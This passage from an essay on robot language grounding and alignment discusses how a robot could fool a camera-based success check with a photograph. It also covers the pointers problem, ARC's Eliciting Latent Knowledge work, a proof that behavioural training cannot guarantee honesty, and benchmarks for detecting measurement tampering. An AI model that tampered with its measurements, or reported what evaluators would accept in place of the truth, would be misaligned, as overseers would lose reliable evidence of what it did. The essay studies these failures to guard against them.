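Training on more rewordings is unlikely to solve the problem. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further examples, some with reworded instructions, and its score on rewordings rose from 81.0% to 85.8%. But each reworded instruction was still paired with its original task. The Goal results suggest that training on several tasks in every scene would help more, because the robot would have to use the words to know what to do. Even then, a robot could memorize which task goes with each sentence without learning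 what the words mean, so the test should include tasks that it has not learned in that scene.

### The cup or the picture of the cup?

If the robot now picks the right cup and follows new instructions, its designers might judge its success with a camera above the sink. The robot could pass this check by carrying the cup to the sink or by hanging a photograph in front of the camera that shows a cup by the sink.

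| Plan | Chance that the cup is by the sink | Chance that the camera shows it there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Carry the cup | 90% | 90% |
| Hang up the photograph | 0% | 99% |

A robot whose goal is to move the cup will carry it, while one whose goal is to produce the right camera image will hang up the photograph instead. If no photograph was available in training, both robots will have carried the cup every time and received the same score. This difference resembles the one between recognising cubes by shape and by colour, but it lies in the robot's goal.

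In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why it is hard even to specify what the first robot should aim at. People care about things like cups, trees and other people's happiness, but have to infer their state from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such things latent variables. We want the cup to be by the sink, not merely to believe that it is.

Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people want by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank worlds low when they notice mass graves, which they usually see in pictures of news reports. The AI might conclude that people mainly want atrocities kept out of the news.

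It is hard to give an AI a goal about the real state of the world, because people describe what they want in terms of their own model of the world. That model may not match the AI's, or may include things that don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, for example, no arrangement of atoms would count as success. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what makes them correspond.

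This resembles the philosophical question of what a word refers to, but answering that question would not be enough. On the historical theory of reference, the robot's word "cup" could refer to cups even if training had given the robot the goal of producing pictures of cups.

### Asking the robot where the cup is

The designers might ask the robot whether the cup is really by the sink. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea. It describes a system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, so that people can choose the plan with the best predicted result. A prediction might look good because the plan tampers with the cameras. The system may represent the tampering internally, and the problem is how to train it to report such facts.

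Suppose people train a model to report where a cup is from camera feeds, using questions whose answers they can check. A model that reports the cup's actual location will answer them all correctly. So will a model that reports what a person watching the feeds would believe, as long as the cameras were accurate throughout training. The two models give different answers only when someone has tampered with the cameras, which is when the designers most need the truth. Even without tampering, a confident report is weak evidence, since current models have described medical images they never received.

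According to *ARC's first technical report*, which announced this work, the core difficulty is mapping between the AI's model of the world and a person's, which is essentially the pointers problem. ARC then offered prizes for solutions. *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case at the time, because for every training method ARC had considered, it could describe a system that would give bad answers despite having the information to give good ones.

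### What have researchers answered since?

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an agent honest if it accurately reports its own beliefs. They show that correct feedback can reward honest answers under certain conditions. But they also prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always right. An agent that predicts what the evaluator will accept can do just as well in training as an honest one.

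The result applies to simulations too. LIBERO's software checks the simulated position of an object, so a camera trick would not count as success. But if the image always matches the object's position in training, a robot could still learn to aim for the right image instead of the right position. The theorem shows that behavioural training cannot rule this out, not that it is likely. It does not settle whether methods that examine the inside of a model could rule it out.

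*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains one such method, which ARC has pursued, using the example of a diamond in a vault. In trustworthy examples, the camera keeps showing the diamond because light keeps reflecting from the same stable object. Researchers would work out how the model internally predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. When the model later makes the same prediction, they would check whether it does so for the same reason. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames, the picture stays the same but the usual explanation no longer holds.

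The method needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one in a large network. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle. The post gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of the diamond problem that researchers can score. Short programs put a diamond object in a list called a vault, and then code written for a protector and a robber changes the contents. Three checks report the greatest hardness in the vault, the greatest shine, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in the vault's description. In the fake cases, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone, for instance because a hard rock has replaced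 it or the code has altered the checks.

The researchers train a detector on some programs they know are free of tampering and many that might not be. In the second group, a fifth of the programs that passed every check were fakes, but the training data did not label them as such. On most of the four datasets, the researchers' techniques beat simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well the techniques would detect tampering that an AI might invent.

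Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, partly answer the question of when one mind's concepts correspond to another's. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The first agent can be sure that the second's variables determine its own if its variable meets two conditions:

- Each observation alone is enough to work out the variable's value.
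- Given that value, the observations carry no further information about each other.

For example, you can work out the temperature of a gas from either of two distant parts of it, and once you know the temperature, learning the details of one part gives you no more information about the other. The conditions can hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions give the same guarantee without further assumptions.

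For the cup, the two observations might be photographs from different angles. Either would normally show where the cup is, but they also share the lighting and the cup's colour, so a variable that meets the second condition has to include those too.

Tampering is a harder problem. If someone fakes the photographs once in 10,000 times, each photograph still leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty on average about whether the cup is there, so the approximate guarantee allows a translation that is wrong every time someone fakes them. Even a perfect translation would only identify what the AI should aim for, without making the AI pursue it.

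### Is reliable behaviour enough?

One could object that following instructions needs no theory of reference. If a robot puts the cup by the sink whenever someone asks, its owner has no practical reason to care what its words refer to. Harnad similarly conceded that a program could do its job with ungrounded symbols.

The tests of robot models give this objection some support. Fei and colleagues could see that the robot had picked up the soup by mistake without first deciding what its word "butter" referred to. On the historical theory, the word may have referred to butter all along, yet the robot still picked up the soup.

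But the same tests show that reliability under ordinary conditions does not ensure reliability under new ones. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of the standard tasks and 0.4% of the new ones. Even a perfect record is evidence only about situations like the ones tested. If a robot succeeds 1,000 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in such situations, because a robot that failed 0.3% of the time would complete 1,000 attempts without failing only about 5% of the time.

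A defender of reliability can reasonably answer that testing more situations would expose the first two failures, since anyone can see that the robot has taken the wrong cup or put it in the wrong place. The third failure is harder to detect because the designers judge success by the camera that the robot has fooled. They can still check on a cup by looking in the kitchen, or leave out a photograph as a trap. But when a task is too large or technical for people to inspect, they may have only their instruments to rely on, and they can set traps only for the tricks they have thought of.

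The defender could also define reliability as success in every possible situation, including those that nobody can check. A robot reliable in this sense would move the real cup even where a photograph would have fooled everyone, and it would be hard to deny that such a robot aims at the cup. But no record of behaviour could establish this reliability, so the designers would still need evidence about how the robot works inside.

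Each failure appears when a regularity in the training data breaks, and each calls for a different connection.

| What changes | What the robot does | Connection it needs | What might provide it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second cup could also fit the description | Takes the wrong cup | From the speaker's phrase to one particular cup | Asking which cup, then keeping track of it by sight |
| Someone asks for a new task in a familiar kitchen | Does the usual task | From the words to the action | Training on several tasks in each scene |
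| A photograph can take the place of the cup | Fixes the picture | From the goal to the cup itself | Judging success by more than one kind of evidence, and checking the robot's internal states |

It also matters whether the robot defers to other speakers. Suppose someone asks for the beech cup, and the robot's cameras can't distinguish beech from elm. Neither better tracking nor training on more tasks would help. If the robot's goal were to fetch whatever its own detector labeled beech, it would have no reason to accept a correction from someone who knows wood.
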